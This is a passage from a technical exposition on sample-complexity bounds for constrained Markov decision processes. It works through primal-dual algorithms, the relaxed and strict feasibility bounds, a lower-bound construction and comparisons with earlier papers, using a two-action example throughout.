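where $\eta$ is a step size and the hat marks a value computed in the estimated model. Clipping sets negative results to 0 and anything above a cap $U$ to $U$. Rounding moves the result to the nearest point on the grid $0,\varepsilon_1,2\varepsilon_1,\dots,U$. The multiplier therefore goes up when the current policy costs more than $b'$ and down when it costs less. Finding $\pi_t$ is an ordinary MDP problem, so any standard solver will do.

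The two-action example from earlier illustrates the procedure. Action 1 has a total reward of 10 and a total cost of 5, action 2 has a reward of 0 and a cost of 1, and the limit is 3. Suppose the estimates are exact, there is no noise or shift, and $\eta=0.5$. At $\lambda=0$ the best policy plays action 1, which exceeds the limit by 2, so $\lambda$ rises to 1. Action 1 is still best at 1 and at 2, so $\lambda$ rises to 3. This is above 2.5, where the two actions tie, so the best policy now plays action 2. Its cost is 2 below the limit, so $\lambda$ drops back to 2 and then alternates between 3 and 2. After 100 rounds, 51 of the policies play action 1 and 49 play action 2. Their mixture has an expected cost of 3.04 and an expected reward of 5.1, close to the fair coin's cost of 3 and reward of 5. After 1,000 rounds the expected cost is 3.004.

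More rounds take more computing but no more data. For relaxed feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues set $T$ to the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^4)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is $10^8$ rounds, ignoring constant factors, and each round requires solving an MDP. They point out that other update rules for the multiplier would also work, provided their errors average out over the rounds, so a faster rule could reduce $T$ without changing the sample bound.

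### Why the average policy is close to optimal

Let $\hat\pi^*$ be the best policy for the estimated problem with limit $b'$. In round $t$, no policy has a higher reward minus $\lambda_t$ times cost than $\pi_t$. Comparing $\pi_t$ with $\hat\pi^*$, whose estimated cost is at most $b'$, gives

$$\hat V_{r_p}^{\hat\pi^*}-\hat V_{r_p}^{\pi_t}\;\le\;\lambda_t\,\big(b'-\hat V_c^{\pi_t}\big).$$

A policy can thus earn less than $\hat\pi^*$ only in a round where it costs less than $b'$ and the multiplier is positive. In such a round the update lowers the multiplier, and the multiplier can only come down as far as earlier rounds have pushed it up. To turn this into a bound, one follows the square of the multiplier. Leaving the rounding aside,

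$$\lambda_{t+1}^2\;\le\;\lambda_t^2-2\eta\,\lambda_t\big(b'-\hat V_c^{\pi_t}\big)+\frac{\eta^2}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

because a policy's cost and the limit differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up the $T$ rounds, with $\lambda_0=0$, shows that the average shortfall in reward is at most $\eta/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$.

A small step size therefore protects the reward. But it also means that the multiplier takes longer to climb to the right level, and the policies exceed the limit in the meantime. The choice $\eta=U(1-\gamma)/\sqrt T$ balances the two effects. Both the mixture's shortfall in reward and its excess over $b'$ are then at most of order

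$$\frac{U}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T},$$

plus a rounding error that the algorithm can make as small as it likes by using a finer grid.

The cap $U$ must be larger than $\lambda^*$, the optimal multiplier of the estimated problem. In the two-action example, $\lambda^*=2.5$. With a cap of 2, the multiplier would rise to 2 and stay there, every later policy would play action 1, and the mixture's cost would approach 5. In general, a policy that exceeds $b'$ by $v$ can earn at most $\lambda^* v$ more reward than $\hat\pi^*$. If $U>\lambda^*$, the penalty at the cap exceeds this gain by at least $(U-\lambda^*)v$. The averaging argument bounds that difference, so $v$ must be small. The cap should not be far above $\lambda^*$, because the number of rounds grows with $U^2$. Vaswani and colleagues set it to about twice their upper bound on $\lambda^*$.

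To find such an upper bound without knowing the solution, they compare the optimal policy with the policy that has the lowest cost, $\pi_{\text{low}}$. The estimated problem is a linear programme over occupancy measures, and for linear programmes the best value under the constraint equals the best penalised value at $\lambda^*$. So

$$\hat V_{r_p}^{\hat\pi^*}\;\ge\;\hat V_{r_p}^{\pi_{\text{low}}}+\lambda^*\big(b'-\hat V_c^{\pi_{\text{low}}}\big).$$

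Rewards are not negative, and their total is at most about $1/(1-\gamma)$. It follows that

$$\lambda^*\;\lesssim\;\frac{1/(1-\gamma)}{b'-\hat V_c^{\pi_{\text{low}}}},$$

which is the largest possible total reward divided by the room under the shifted limit. In the two-action example this gives $10/2=5$, twice the true value. The amount of room under $b'$ is where relaxed and strict feasibility part ways.

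### Why the algorithm needs noise and a grid

The argument so far applies only to the estimated model. The mixture must also do well in the real environment, so its estimated reward and cost must be close to the true ones.

For a policy that someone fixed before seeing the data, this is fairly easy. The total value of the next state varies by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so averaging over $N$ samples leaves an error of about $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt N)$ per step. The errors add up over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which suggests that $N$ has to be of order $1/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$. But the next state's value can't be highly uncertain at every step, because the variance of the total over the whole run is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Working with variances instead of ranges saves one factor, and

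$$N\approx\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples per state and action are enough, up to constants and logarithms.

The algorithm doesn't fix the policies $\pi_t$ in advance, however. It picks them because they look good in the estimated model, and estimation errors can make a policy look better than it is. One way to guard against this is to require accurate estimates for all $A^S$ deterministic policies at once, which multiplies $N$ by about $\log(A^S) = S\log A$. The total would then grow with $S^2A$ instead of $SA$.

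Vaswani and colleagues avoid the extra factor of $S$ with a technique that Gen Li and colleagues developed for ordinary MDPs. For one state $s$ and action $a$, they modify the estimated MDP so that choosing $a$ in $s$ keeps the agent in $s$ forever and gives a reward $u$ at every step. The modified MDP doesn't use the $N$ samples from $(s,a)$, but for the right value of $u$ it has the same optimal policy as the unmodified estimated MDP. That value depends on the data, but if the best action in every state beats the second best by a clear gap, any nearby value of $u$ gives the same policy, so a finite list of values is enough. The resulting list of policies includes the optimal one and is independent of the samples from $(s,a)$, so the usual bounds for fixed policies apply to each policy on it. $N$ grows only logarithmically with the length of the list.

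The technique fails if two actions tie, so the algorithm adds random noise to the rewards. An exact tie then has probability zero, and a near tie is unlikely.

Noise can't prevent ties unless the multiplier is also rounded to a grid. In the two-action example, as $\lambda$ increases continuously from 0, it must pass through a value where the two actions tie, and noise only moves that value. If the noise adds 0.02 to the total reward of action 1, the tie moves from 2.5 to 2.505. On a grid with a spacing of 0.5, the multiplier can be 2.5 or 3 but never 2.505. Because the multiplier is capped, the grid has finitely many values, and with high probability the noise keeps all of them away from ties.

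The gap that this guarantees is tiny. With 100 states, 10 actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formulas for relaxed feasibility give a grid of about 600 million points and a gap of about $3\times10^{-20}$. But $N$ depends only on the logarithm of such quantities, which is about 70 here. This doesn't change the order of the bound up to logarithmic factors, but a factor of 70 in the number of samples is not negligible in practice.

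This analysis also explains why the algorithm solves the CMDP through a sequence of ordinary MDPs. The technique doesn't apply directly to the best policy of a CMDP, because that policy may have to randomise, but it does apply to each $\pi_t$. Averaging over the $\pi_t$ keeps the estimates for the mixture just as accurate.

### The relaxed bound

Under relaxed feasibility, the algorithm loosens the limit to $b'=b+\tfrac38\varepsilon$ because the cost of the true optimal policy $\pi^*$ often equals the original limit $b$. If the estimates overstate that cost even slightly, the estimated problem with limit $b$ excludes $\pi^*$, and there may be no comparable policy left. In the two-action example, overstating the cost of action 2 by 0.1 raises the estimated cost of the fair coin to 3.05. With the looser limit, $\pi^*$ remains a candidate as long as the error in its cost is at most $\tfrac38\varepsilon$.

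The mixture's true cost can exceed $b$ by at most $\varepsilon$, because the algorithm loosened the limit by $\tfrac38\varepsilon$, the multiplier updates leave an excess of up to $\tfrac14\varepsilon$, and the estimated cost may be too low by up to $\tfrac38\varepsilon$. The loss in reward is also at most $\varepsilon$. The noise accounts for at most $\tfrac14\varepsilon$ of it when $\omega=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/8$, and the multiplier updates, the estimation error for $\pi^*$, and the estimation error for the mixture account for up to $\tfrac14\varepsilon$ each.

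All the estimates thus need an accuracy of order $\varepsilon$ and no better. With $N$ of order $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ for each of the $SA$ pairs, the total number of transitions is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

This matches the benchmark for ordinary MDPs, so up to logarithms the constraint adds nothing to the amount of data.

The Slater constant $\zeta$ has dropped out because loosening the limit creates room of its own. Even if $\zeta=0$, the shifted limit leaves room of order $\varepsilon$ in the estimated problem. The optimal multiplier is then at most of order

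$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},$$

whatever $\zeta$ is. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is 100, which may look worrying, since an error in the cost seems to count 100 times as much as an error in the reward. It doesn't, because the algorithm uses $r_p-\lambda c$ only to select policies. The proof then bounds the errors in the reward and the cost of each selected policy separately, and both are on their usual scale. A large multiplier means more rounds and a slightly larger logarithm, but it doesn't multiply the number of samples.

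Vaswani and colleagues prove this for every $\varepsilon$ up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible total reward. A later paper, *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025), gets the same rate with a more general method, but only for $\varepsilon\le(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.9$, this limits $\varepsilon$ to at most 0.01, while total reward can reach 10. Even under relaxed feasibility, where small violations are acceptable, the later paper's procedure caps the multiplier at order $1/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$ and so requires $\zeta$ to be positive, unlike that of Vaswani and colleagues.

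### The strict bound

If no violation is acceptable, the algorithm has to tighten the limit from $b$ to $b'=b-\Delta$. The mixture's estimated cost is then at most $b-\Delta$ plus the error left by the multiplier updates. If this error and the estimation error add up to less than $\Delta$, the true cost is at most $b$.

Tightening the limit costs reward, and the next step is to bound how much. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ may not meet the tighter limit in the estimated problem. It does meet the looser limit $b+\Delta$, provided the error in its estimated cost is at most $\Delta$. The best estimated reward under $b+\Delta$ is therefore at least the estimated reward of $\pi^*$, and what remains is to compare the best rewards under the two limits. They are $2\Delta$ apart. The optimal multiplier at the tighter limit is the most that a unit of extra cost allowance can be worth anywhere between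 them, so the loss is at most

$$2\Delta\lambda^*.$$

In the two-action example, lowering the limit from 3.1 to 2.9 reduces the best reward from 5.25 to 4.75. The difference is 0.5, which equals $2\times0.1\times2.5$.

How large $\lambda^*$ can be depends again on the room under the shifted limit. This time the shift reduces the room. As long as $\Delta$ and the estimation error together take up no more than half of $\zeta$, the room is at least $\zeta/2$, and $\lambda^*$ is at most of order $1/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. The loss in reward is then of order $\Delta/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$, and keeping it below $\varepsilon$ requires

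$$\Delta\;\approx\;\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)\,\zeta$$

up to a constant. Since $\varepsilon$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, this $\Delta$ is never more than a small fraction of $\zeta$, so the tightened problem always has a solution. The algorithm has to know $\zeta$ to set $\Delta$, though an estimate will do.

The learner now needs the cost to within $\Delta$, while an accuracy of order $\varepsilon$ is still enough for the reward. Because the same samples serve both purposes, the more demanding requirement determines $N$. Replacing $\varepsilon$ by $\Delta$ in the formula for $N$ gives $1/((1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2)$ samples per pair, and a total of

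$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right)$$

transitions. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order.

The strict bound is $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$ times the relaxed one. This factor is the square of the ratio of the largest possible total cost to $\zeta$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the largest total is 10. If $\zeta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the learner has to estimate the cost to within about 0.01, and the strict bound is 100 times the relaxed one. If $\zeta=0.1$ with the same $\varepsilon$, it has to estimate the cost to within about 0.001, and the factor is 10,000. The factor would fall to 1 only at $\zeta=10$, but then the cost limit would also be 10 and no policy could exceed it.

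These numbers describe the worst case. In the two-action example, the multiplier is 2.5 for every limit between 1 and 5. At a limit of 1.1, where $\zeta=0.1$, the general bound on the multiplier is $10/0.1=100$, so the algorithm tightens the limit as if each unit of cost might be worth 100 units of reward. If the designer could show beforehand that it is worth only 2.5, a tightening of about $\varepsilon/2.5$ would be enough, as long as this stayed well below $\zeta$, and the learner would need far fewer samples. Without such knowledge, the algorithm needs the extra samples in case small changes to the limit have a large effect on reward.

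Later papers have reused this argument. The 2025 paper on linear CMDPs derives its strict bound by replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon\zeta(1-\gamma)$ in the relaxed analysis, which multiplies the number of samples by $1/(\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2)$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which studies long-run averages instead of discounted totals, also combines a tightened limit, a capped multiplier, a grid and random noise. Liu and colleagues obtain the corresponding rates for online access with a different algorithm.

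### How the bounds compare with earlier ones

Before this work, the best bound for relaxed feasibility with an estimated model came from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Kalathil and Shakkottai, 2021). Its algorithm also samples every state-action pair equally often and estimates the transition probabilities. The estimated problem might have no solution, since errors can push the cost of every policy over the limit. To address this without shifting the limit, the algorithm searches over all transition probabilities that are plausible given the data, and chooses the policy and plausible model that together give the highest reward while meeting the limit. The true model is very likely to be among the plausible ones, so a solution very likely exists, and an extended linear programme finds it.

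The returned policy violates the limit by at most $\varepsilon$, and the algorithm needs about

$$\frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

transitions. For 1,000 states this is 1,000 times the bound of Vaswani and colleagues. The second factor of $S$ arises because HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues require accurate estimates for all policies at once. They explain that the usual way of avoiding this relies on the Bellman equation, which characterises the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP but not that of a CMDP.

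Both results are upper bounds, so the comparison doesn't show that the older algorithm really needs 1,000 times as much data. The gap may exist because nobody has found a sharper analysis. Vaswani and colleagues prove their bound for a method that solves the estimated CMDP through a particular sequence of ordinary MDPs. For an arbitrary solver, including an off-the-shelf linear programming solver, the bound they can give still contains $S^2A$. They leave open whether such a solver would do as well with less data. The question matters in practice because solving one linear programme is much simpler than solving a hundred million MDPs.

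For strict feasibility, the closest predecessor is *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021). An earlier zero-violation algorithm by Wei, Liu and Ying needed on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples. Bai and colleagues reduced this to the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the data by 4 instead of 32. They too tighten the limit slightly and show that this reduces the reward by at most the tightening divided by the Slater constant, in units where totals lie between 0 and 1.

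Their algorithm keeps a running estimate of the optimal occupancy measure instead of building a table of transition probabilities. It repeatedly draws a state and action, mostly according to that estimate, samples one next state from the simulator, and uses the result to update both the estimate and the multipliers. At the end it averages its estimates and derives a single randomised policy from the average, rather than a mixture of policies. The average doesn't exactly satisfy the flow conditions of an occupancy measure, but a separate step of the proof shows that the policy derived from it still meets the limit.

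For one constraint, Bai and colleagues state their bound as about $SA/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ transitions. At first sight this beats the strict bound of Vaswani and colleagues by three factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$. But Bai and colleagues multiply every total by $1-\gamma$, so that it can't exceed 1. An accuracy of $\varepsilon$ on the ordinary scale is therefore an accuracy of $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ on theirs, and the Slater constant shrinks in the same way. Substituting both gives

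$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\big[(1-\gamma)\varepsilon\big]^2\big[(1-\gamma)\zeta\big]^2}=\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

On a common scale, the bound of Vaswani and colleagues is smaller by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.

Bai and colleagues obtain the same bound for relaxed feasibility by leaving the limit unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues translate it as $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, which rescales $\varepsilon$ but not $\zeta$. Rescaling both gives the sixth power of $1-\gamma$ again. Under either translation, the newer relaxed bound has a better dependence on $1-\gamma$ and, unlike the older one, doesn't get worse as $\zeta$ shrinks.

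The two strict guarantees also differ in whether they apply to a single training run. Bai and colleagues prove that the expected cost of the returned policy is within the limit on average over the randomness of learning. Half of all training runs could therefore produce a policy slightly above the limit if the other half produced policies equally far below it. Vaswani and colleagues prove that a single run meets the limit with high probability, which is the guarantee needed by someone who trains a system once and then deploys it.

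Bai and colleagues also tested tightening in a small simulation. A server handles a queue of at most five customers, and in each time slot the learner chooses how fast to serve and how many arrivals to admit, subject to one constraint on service and one on arrivals. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps each, with and without tightening. With tightening, the average constraint values stayed on the safe side of the limit, and the reward was about the same as without it. This supports the basic idea, but the problem is very easy. The discount factor is 0.5, so totals are at most twice the largest single-step value, and the experiment gives little evidence about how the number of samples needed for zero violation grows when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The size of the tightening also depends on a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.02, but a designer with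 a different problem would have to find a suitable value some other way.

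## Why zero violation needs more data

The strict bound exceeds the relaxed one by a factor of about $(H/\zeta)^2$, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ in the discounted case. A learner that may not exceed the limit at all must give up reward when it is uncertain about cost, and even a small uncertainty can mean giving up a lot. The two-action example shows this with a single wrong estimate.

### One wrong estimate

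Action 1 has a total reward of 10 and a total cost of 5, action 2 has a reward of 0 and a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 3. The best policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 and earns an expected reward of 5. Suppose the learner knows all of these numbers except the cost of action 2, and its estimate of that cost is off by 0.2.

If the learner overestimates the cost of action 2 as 1.2, it calculates that playing action 1 with probability $p$ costs $1.2+3.8p$. This reaches the limit of 3 at $p=0.474$, so the learner plays action 2 with probability 0.526. It earns 4.74, about 0.26 less than the optimal policy. Its policy's true cost is only 2.89, which is below the limit, but the learner estimates it as 3.

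If it underestimates the cost as 0.8, it sets $p=0.524$ and earns 5.24, which is more than any policy within the limit can earn. The policy's true cost is about 3.095, so it satisfies relaxed feasibility for any $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.095 but violates strict feasibility however large $\varepsilon$ is.

The learner can't tell which of the two errors it has made, so it needs a shifted limit that works for both. A shift of 0.1 is enough here:

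| Limit the learner uses | Action 2 estimated at 1.2 | Action 2 estimated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | reward 5.00, true cost 3.00 | reward 5.48, true cost 3.19 |
| 3.0 | reward 4.74, true cost 2.89 | reward 5.24, true cost 3.10 |
| 2.9 | reward 4.47, true cost 2.79 | reward 5.00, true cost 3.00 |

With the looser limit of 3.1, the learner never loses reward but can exceed the true limit by up to 0.19. Tightening the limit to 2.9 keeps the learner within the true limit but can reduce its reward by up to 0.53.

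If the two actions instead cost 3.5 and 2.5, $\zeta$ falls from 2 to 0.5. The fair coin is still the best policy, with a reward of 5 and a cost of 3. If the learner again overestimates the cost of action 2 by 0.2, it estimates its policy's cost as $2.7+0.8p$, sets $p=0.375$ and earns 3.75. This is 1.25 less than the best policy earns, a loss nearly five times as large as before.

In both versions, the error adds 0.1 to the estimated cost of the fair coin, and the learner removes that 0.1 by playing action 2 more often. When $\zeta=2$, shifting all the probability from action 1 to action 2 would lower the estimated cost by 3.8, so the learner has to shift $0.1/3.8=0.026$. When $\zeta=0.5$, the same shift would lower the estimated cost by only 0.8, so the learner has to shift $0.1/0.8=0.125$. The learner loses 10 in reward per unit of probability shifted.

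A smaller $\zeta$ hardly changes the effect of an underestimate. With $\zeta=0.5$ and the cost of action 2 estimated at 2.3, the learner sets $p=0.583$ and its true cost is 3.083, compared with 3.095 before. Because a smaller $\zeta$ makes the loss of reward much worse but not the violation, it matters for strict feasibility but not for relaxed feasibility.

Vaswani and colleagues use a two-action problem of this form to motivate their lower bound. If the costs are $b+\zeta$ and $b-\zeta$, the rewards are $H$ and 0, and the learner overestimates the lower cost by $\varepsilon'$, the loss is

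$$\frac{H\varepsilon'}{2(2\zeta-\varepsilon')}\;\approx\;\frac{H\varepsilon'}{4\zeta}.$$

The approximation holds while $\varepsilon'$ is small compared with $\zeta$. Once the error reaches $\zeta$, the learner estimates that even action 2 uses up the whole limit, so it always plays action 2 and earns no reward.

### From an error in cost to a loss of reward

The same reasoning works for any CMDP. Take the best policy within the limit and mix it with the lowest-cost policy, whose expected cost is at most $b-\zeta$. Giving the lowest-cost policy a weight of $\theta$ brings the expected cost down to at most $b-\theta\zeta$ and loses at most $\theta H$ in reward, because no policy earns more than $H$. To lower the cost by $\varepsilon'$, the learner needs $\theta=\varepsilon'/\zeta$, so it loses at most

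$$\frac{H\varepsilon'}{\zeta}.$$

The loss in the two-action example is about a quarter of what the formula gives, but other problems come closer. For example, if action 1 had a cost of exactly 3 and action 2 a cost of 1, the best policy would always play action 1 and earn 10. Overestimating the cost of action 1 by 0.2 would reduce $p$ to 0.909 and the reward by 0.91, while the formula gives a loss of 1.

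To keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, the learner needs $\varepsilon'$ to be about $\varepsilon\zeta/H$. Errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so the learner needs $(H/\zeta)^2$ times as much data. At $H=10$, this factor is 25 for $\zeta=2$ and 400 for $\zeta=0.5$. The ratio $H/\zeta$ also bounds the Lagrange multiplier in the analysis of the simulator algorithm. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) gives a bound of the same order for several constraints.

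Errors in the reward are less harmful. If the estimated reward of every policy is within $\varepsilon'$ of the truth, the policy with the highest estimated reward is at most $2\varepsilon'$ worse than the best policy. In the two-action example, a learner that estimates the reward of action 1 as 9.8 instead of 10 still plays action 1 as often as the limit allows.

A learner can also avoid violations without the extra data if it accepts less reward. It runs the relaxed algorithm with limit $b-\varepsilon$ instead of $b$. With high probability, the returned policy exceeds $b-\varepsilon$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so it stays within $b$. This requires $\varepsilon \le \zeta$, since otherwise no policy meets the lower limit. But the reward guarantee then compares the policy with the best one under $b-\varepsilon$.

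In the original two-action example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the best reward under a limit of 2.9 is 4.75, so the learner can guarantee 4.65. Strict feasibility requires at least 4.9. With $\zeta=0.5$, the best reward under the same limit is 4, and the guarantee falls to 3.9. Strict feasibility therefore needs so much more data because it demands both zero violation and a reward within $\varepsilon$ of $V_r^*$.

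### Why a better algorithm can't avoid the extra data

The argument so far shows that an error in cost can be expensive for a learner that tightens its limit. A different algorithm might conceivably avoid the problem. Vaswani and colleagues rule this out by proving that, in the worst case, any algorithm that achieves strict feasibility with probability at least $1-\delta$ needs

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{SA\,\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right)$$

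samples from the generative model. Up to logarithms, this matches the upper bound for their own algorithm.

The proof constructs $SA+1$ CMDPs that are almost identical. In each of them, the agent starts at the root of a branching tree and follows a path to one of $S+1$ gates. At the gate it chooses between two branches, much like the two actions in the example. The safe branch earns nothing and has a total cost of $b-\zeta$. The rewarding branch earns a total of order $H$, but its cost exceeds $b$ by an amount proportional to $\zeta$. (Vaswani and colleagues write this with constraint rewards, and the description here converts them to costs.)

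The rewarding branch leads to a state where the agent earns 1 at every step until it falls into a dead end, which has no reward and the maximum cost. In that state it has $A$ actions to choose from, and they differ only in the probability of staying. A higher probability of staying means more reward and less cost. There are three possible values, $q_0<q_1<q_2$:

- In the base CMDP, every action behind gates 1 to $S$ has probability $q_0$. Gate 0 has a single action, with probability $q_1$, so the best policy goes to gate 0.
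- In each of the other $SA$ CMDPs, one action behind one of the gates 1 to $S$ has probability $q_2$ instead of $q_0$. The best policy goes to that gate and uses that action.

Each of the $SA$ variants therefore differs from the base in a single transition probability. The difference between $q_2$ and $q_0$ is of order $\varepsilon'/H^2$, which changes the total cost of the branch by about $\varepsilon'=\varepsilon\zeta/H$. If $H=10$, $\zeta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the probability changes by 0.0001 and the total cost by 0.01, ignoring constants.

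Without a cost limit, the learner could ignore such a small difference, because it changes the branch's total reward by only about $\varepsilon'$, far less than the permitted shortfall $\varepsilon$. With a limit, the agent can also take a branch more often if its cost is lower, and this can raise the reward by more than $\varepsilon$.

The two-action example with $\zeta=0.5$ shows why the learner must find out which CMDP it is in. Suppose action 1 has a cost of either 3.5 or 3.3. If the cost is 3.5, the best policy plays action 1 with probability 0.5 and gets a reward of 5. If the cost is 3.3, the best policy plays it with probability 0.625 and gets a reward of 6.25. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the learner must play action 1 with probability at most 0.5 in the first case, to stay within the cost limit, and at least 0.575 in the second, to get within 0.5 of the best reward, so no single policy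 works for both.

Under relaxed feasibility, the learner could play action 1 with probability 0.625 in either case. If the action cost 3.5, the policy's expected cost would be 3.125, which exceeds the limit by much less than the tolerance of 0.5. In the construction by Vaswani and colleagues, the violation from confusing two CMDPs is also within the tolerance, because it is only of order $\varepsilon'$, so their lower bound doesn't apply to relaxed feasibility.

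We still need to show that telling the CMDPs apart takes many samples. Suppose an algorithm achieves strict feasibility on the whole family. Consider the event that it returns a policy that goes to gate 0 and takes the rewarding branch nearly as often as the limit allows. This event must have probability at least $1-\delta$ in the base CMDP but less than $\delta$ in any variant, because the policy would earn too little there.

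Now pick one variant and count how often the algorithm queries the action that differs. If $n$ queries of that action lead to $k$ stays and $n-k$ departures, the probability of the data in the variant divided by their probability in the base is

$$\left(\frac{q_2}{q_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-q_2}{1-q_0}\right)^{n-k}.$$

All other samples have the same probability in both CMDPs, so they cancel out of the likelihood ratio. If this ratio is not too small, anything the algorithm is likely to do in the base CMDP also has a noticeable probability in the variant.

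For example, suppose the probability of leaving is 0.1 in the base and 0.0999 in the variant. After a million queries, the expected numbers of departures are 100,000 and 99,900, but chance moves the count by about 300, so the data are almost as likely in one CMDP as in the other. The expected difference does not equal the random variation until about 9 million queries, when both are about 900.

In general, the number of queries at which this happens is the variance of one query, about $1/H$, divided by the square of the difference in probability:

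$$\frac{1/H}{(\varepsilon'/H^2)^2}=\frac{H^3}{\varepsilon'^2}=\frac{H^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

Vaswani and colleagues show that if the algorithm makes fewer queries than a small constant times this number times $\log(1/\delta)$, then with probability at least 4/5 the base CMDP produces data whose likelihood ratio is at least $4\delta$. The event about gate 0 then has probability at least $4\delta(4/5-\delta)$ in the variant, which is at least $3\delta$ when $\delta\le 0.05$. This contradicts the requirement that the probability be less than $\delta$, so the algorithm must query the action more often. Any of the $SA$ candidates could be the action that differs, so the algorithm must query all of them that often, which gives the factor $SA$.

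The theorem applies only when the horizon is long and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small. The discount factor $\gamma$ must exceed a constant $\gamma_0$ between $1-1/\log S$ and 1, because the gates are about $\log_2 S$ steps from the start and heavy discounting would make everything behind them irrelevant. With 1,000 states and natural logarithms, $\gamma_0$ is above 0.855. The accuracy $\varepsilon$ must be below a constant $\varepsilon_0$, which is at most the smaller of $H$ and $\gamma H^2/\zeta$, and $\delta$ must be below a constant $\delta_0$. Vaswani and colleagues prove that suitable constants exist but don't give their values, so the theorem shows how the data requirement grows without giving a minimum for a specific task.

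The factor $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ also appears in problems without discounting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* obtains it for long-run averages, also by changing a single action in a base problem. Liu and colleagues extend the discounted lower bound to episodic problems.

### When the room under the limit shrinks to zero

The strict bound grows to infinity as $\zeta$ approaches zero. For an example with $\zeta=0$, suppose the limit is 1 and there are two actions, with costs of 1 and 1.001. The learner has to know for certain which action costs 1, since even a small probability of playing the other one breaks the limit. Telling the actions apart takes more samples when their costs are closer, so no finite number is enough for every CMDP with $\zeta=0$.

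The same difficulty affects the procedure that Vaswani and colleagues use to estimate $\zeta$. It starts with a guess of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and halves it repeatedly. For each guess, it takes enough samples to estimate the lowest achievable cost to within that guess, and it stops when the estimated room under the limit is at least nine times the guess. If $\zeta=0$, there is no room under the limit, so the procedure is unlikely ever to stop. Otherwise, the result is within 20% of the true $\zeta$ with high probability, and the procedure needs about $1/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ samples for each state and action. The strict bound for finding the policy is 10,000 times as large at $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

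A designer may know from the start that some policy leaves at least a certain amount of room in the constraints, for example because the robot can stand still. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* notes that any such lower bound on $\zeta$ can replace the true value. The number of samples then depends on the lower bound, so a more cautious bound requires more data.

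Under relaxed feasibility, the bound stays the same as $\zeta$ shrinks, but the guarantee becomes less meaningful. In the original two-action example with a limit of 1, the only policy within the limit always plays action 2 and earns nothing. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the learner may return a policy that plays action 1 with probability 0.125. This policy earns 1.25 but has an expected cost of 1.5, which is 50% above the limit.

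### Worst-case and instance-dependent rates

The lower bound is for a family of problems that Vaswani and colleagues designed to be hard. Many real tasks are easier, and instance-dependent bounds are meant to account for this by including quantities that measure how hard a particular problem is.

In an ordinary MDP, the main such quantity is the gap between the best action and the second best in each state. If the gap is large, a rough estimate is enough to identify the best action, and the learner needs no further accuracy once it has done this in every state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of sample bounds, describes a later refinement in which a state with a tiny gap matters only in proportion to how often any policy can visit it, so the learner need not waste samples on states it can hardly reach.

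A CMDP has no such gap between policies. In the two-action example, playing action 1 with probability 0.499 is almost as good as 0.5, and 0.4999 is better still. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing only the corners of the linear programme over occupancy measures. The example has two corners within the limit, at $p=0$ and $p=0.5$, with rewards of 0 and 5. These rewards are far enough apart for the learner to quickly work out which corner is better.

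Their algorithm uses a generative model and has two parts. The first part identifies which state-action pairs the optimal corner uses and which limits that corner reaches exactly. It removes each pair from the estimated linear programme and checks whether the best reward falls by more than the estimation error could explain. It then tests the constraints in a similar way.

Once the algorithm knows the corner, it can find the policy by solving a set of linear equations. It solves them again after every round of samples, adjusting the right-hand side each time. To do this, it treats the limit as a budget for the whole run, subtracts the costs observed so far, and spreads the remainder evenly over the remaining rounds. If earlier solutions used too little of the budget, later ones use more, so the errors tend to cancel in the average of all the solutions, which gives the final policy.

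For $K$ constraints, Jiang and Ye prove a bound of order

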